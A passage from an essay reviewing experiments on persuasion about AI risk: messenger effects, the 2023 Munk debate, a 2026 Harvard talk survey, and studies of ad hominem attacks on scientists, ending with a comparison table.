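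Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, compared a text about experts' fears with three others, including a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. Most of his 100 readers said the text they read had made them more concerned, but he found no statistically significant difference between the four texts. With about 25 readers per text, his study could have detected only a large difference, and 20 of the participants were his friends and relatives.

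A larger experiment on messengers, published by the IZA institute in Bonn, concerned AI's effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts. Each text either praised AI for saving energy or criticised it for using too much, and came from either a scientist or a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

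| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The figures are differences from the control group, whose average rating was 8.5. Responses depended heavily on what the text said and hardly at all on who said it. Of the many outcomes Brodeur and colleagues measured, the messenger clearly affected only one, whether people wanted a refrigerator with AI. With so many comparisons, this result could easily be due to chance.

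This is good evidence that people don't automatically give a scientist more weight than a journalist, but weak evidence about the messengers in the dispute over AI risk. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so both texts relied on scientific authority. Neither messenger had an obvious financial interest or had been attacked, whereas Altman and Amodei have obvious financial interests and have been attacked. A claim about electricity use is also easier to accept from a stranger than a claim that everyone may die.

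Another of their findings is relevant to the argument over distraction. People who read that AI uses too much energy became 10.5 points more pessimistic, on the same kind of scale, about its effect on humanity as a whole. Hoes and Gilardi found hints of a similar spillover in the other direction among people who read headlines about extinction.

### A debate and a talk

People who attend a debate may hear arguments for more than an hour, much longer than the few minutes it takes to read a short text. On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on the claim that AI research "poses an existential threat". Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the claim, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Before the debate 67% of the audience agreed with the claim, and 92% said they might change their minds.

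The format awards victory to the side that gains votes, and the sceptics won, but the size of their win is uncertain. According to von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), the voting system broke down at the end and the organisers had to collect votes by email. In the video of the event, the final figure was 61% in favour, but the organisers later changed it to 64%. They have not said how many people replied.

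A fall from 67% to 64% could have occurred without anyone changing their mind if people who agreed with the claim were about 12% less likely than the others to answer the email. Munk Debates (2023) also published a statement that only 3% of the audience "changed their opinions". But three points is the net change, and more people could have changed their opinions, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

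Von Wendt, who thinks Bengio and Tegmark had the better arguments, speculates that they may have lost because Mitchell made LeCun look like a reasonable moderate. She called Bengio and Tegmark's fears ungrounded speculation and science fiction, while LeCun accepted that superintelligence is possible. Another viewer thought Mitchell simply came across as confident. We can't tell from the votes which explanation is right, or whether the debate persuaded anyone, which supports Pinker's low opinion of debates that end in an audience vote.

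*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) has better data on a smaller audience. On 11 March 2026, Soares presented the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a 13-minute talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin, a physicist there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised common objections, after which the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares were able to match surveys completed before and after the event for 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended.

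The survey asked for the probability that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median makes the change look larger because it moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

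| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing at all. Newcomers moved most, and the only self-described experts who moved went down, though two experts are too few to show a trend. The broader pattern is plausible, since people learn less from an argument they already know. People who studied both sides for eight weeks in the Forecasting Research Institute's project also hardly changed their views.

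The event also suggests that objections don't always cancel out an argument, although they seemed to in AI Impacts' first poll. Soares was there to answer Kestin's objections, whereas the people in the poll read counterarguments without any reply. This difference might matter to anyone planning a debate, but the two studies are too different to show that it does.

Several features of the Harvard study make it hard to generalise from. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its average estimate was already about 50% before Soares spoke. There was no control group. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and if they left because the talk had not impressed them, the matched sample exaggerates the talk's effect. The survey asked about prior knowledge only at the end, when people the talk had just convinced may have been readier to admit how little they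 had known. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits, as well as the social pressure to agree with a speaker. Soares also had a stake in the result, because he was evaluating his own talk about his book.

### Attacks on the speaker

None of these studies tested a personal attack. The best evidence on such attacks comes from disputes about science in general. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists*, Barnes and colleagues (2018) asked 439 college students and 199 other adults to rate their attitudes to a series of scientific claims. Each claim came with a criticism of its evidence, an attack on the scientist who made it, or both. Attacks on the scientist seemed to lower the ratings about as much as criticism of the evidence did, and alleging a conflict of interest lowered them about as much as alleging fraud.

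Participants couldn't examine the evidence themselves, so they were right to respond to some of these attacks. But a conflict of interest is a reason to check a result, while fraud means that the result may be made up. If audiences treat the two alike, alleging a conflict of interest does as much damage as alleging fraud and is easier, because the attacker can point to a salary or a grant without having to show that anyone lied. This may be why nearly every party to the AI dispute makes such allegations, including Sacks when he criticizes Anthropic and the critics who say that extinction warnings sell chatbots.

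Labeling a source as politically biased can also make its arguments less persuasive. In a preregistered experiment, 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Some first read a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party. The warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, and warned participants argued back more and were less receptive. The arguments still persuaded people who had been given a reason to distrust their source. People may defend or distrust a human speaker differently than a chatbot, though.

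In September 2026, accelerationists tried to tie AI safety to the "woke" left, which was much the same kind of warning. By analogy, it would have made Republicans less receptive to people like Coxon, but not completely unreceptive. The polls from that autumn can't confirm this.

Rudeness seems to work differently from an allegation of bias. In *The "Nasty Effect"*, Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014) had 1,183 Americans read the same balanced blog post about nanosilver, a material whose risks were unfamiliar to most of them. Some saw polite comments below the post and others saw comments with insults. Compared with polite comments, the insults widened the gap in perceived risk between readers who had supported the technology beforehand and those who had not. If insults about AI have the same effect, they would push existing camps further apart and do little to win over opponents.

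Aggressive language can also hurt the speaker who uses it. In *Hot topics in science communication*, König and Jucks (2019) showed people an online scientific debate and varied whether one speaker was introduced as a scientist or a lobbyist, and whether he used aggressive language. People trusted him less when he was called a lobbyist, but found his information just as credible. When he was aggressive, they found both him and his information less trustworthy. The lobbyist finding is more encouraging than Barnes and colleagues' result, since it suggests that people can distrust a speaker and still consider what he says. However, König and Jucks only told people the man's occupation, whereas Barnes and colleagues added an accusation.

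Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how labels such as "doomer", "decel" or "cult" affect opinions about AI. The closest attempt is AIPI's July 2024 poll on SB 1047, which included the opponents' charge of "fear mongering", but respondents read it together with several other objections, so its effect is unknown. People on both sides who say such labels work or backfire are guessing.

Researchers could run this experiment without much difficulty. They could give everyone the same short argument by the same computer scientist, and randomly vary whether an introduction calls her a researcher, a "doomer" or someone whose institute receives money from donors worried about extinction. Another version could test an accelerationist with shares in AI companies. Asking separately about the speaker and the argument would show whether an attack on the speaker also changes how people judge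 the argument. Half the participants could also read a reply, and all of them could answer the questions again a few weeks later. Georgiadis did not check how long her effect lasted, and Kestin and Soares surveyed people only on the evening of the talk.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Design | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans chose among 18 messages | Jobs and children first, extinction last | Measures preference between messages, not changes in belief |
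| Engagious | Two rounds of focus groups, with a revised script | A real break-in persuaded conservatives where executives had not | Several changes at once; unnamed client; no numbers |
| Master's student | 1,200 Americans, three articles and a control group | Fear raised perceived risk and support for a pause most | One article for each emotion |
| *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* | 1,794 people, one victim or statistics | Stories about one victim raised concern more | Mostly harms that AI already does |
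| Georgiadis | 500 people, before and after one article or video | Estimates of extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3% | No control group |
| AI Impacts | 500 Americans in the main poll, eleven arguments including a decoy | Estimates rose by about 1.3% | Informal analysis; much noise |
| Wilson | 100 Americans, four texts | No significant difference between texts | Too small; included friends and family |
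| Brodeur and colleagues | 2,142 Americans, scientist or news outlet | Content mattered, messenger hardly did | About energy use, not extinction |
| Munk Debate | Audience votes before and after | Agreement fell from 67% to 64% | Second vote by email, with unknown turnout |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people, before and after a talk | Mean estimate rose 6 points, newcomers' most | Self-selected audience; speaker was co-author |
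| Barnes and colleagues | 439 students and 199 adults, attacks on scientists or evidence | A conflict of interest hurt a claim about as much as fraud | Participants could not check the evidence |
| Warning about ChatGPT | 2,144 Americans, with or without a warning of political bias | Persuasion fell by 28% | The target was a chatbot, not a person |
| Anderson and colleagues | 1,183 Americans, polite or rude comments | Rude comments polarised readers | About nanotechnology |
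| König and Jucks | Online debate, neutral or aggressive speaker | Aggression lowered trust and credibility | One staged debate on another subject |
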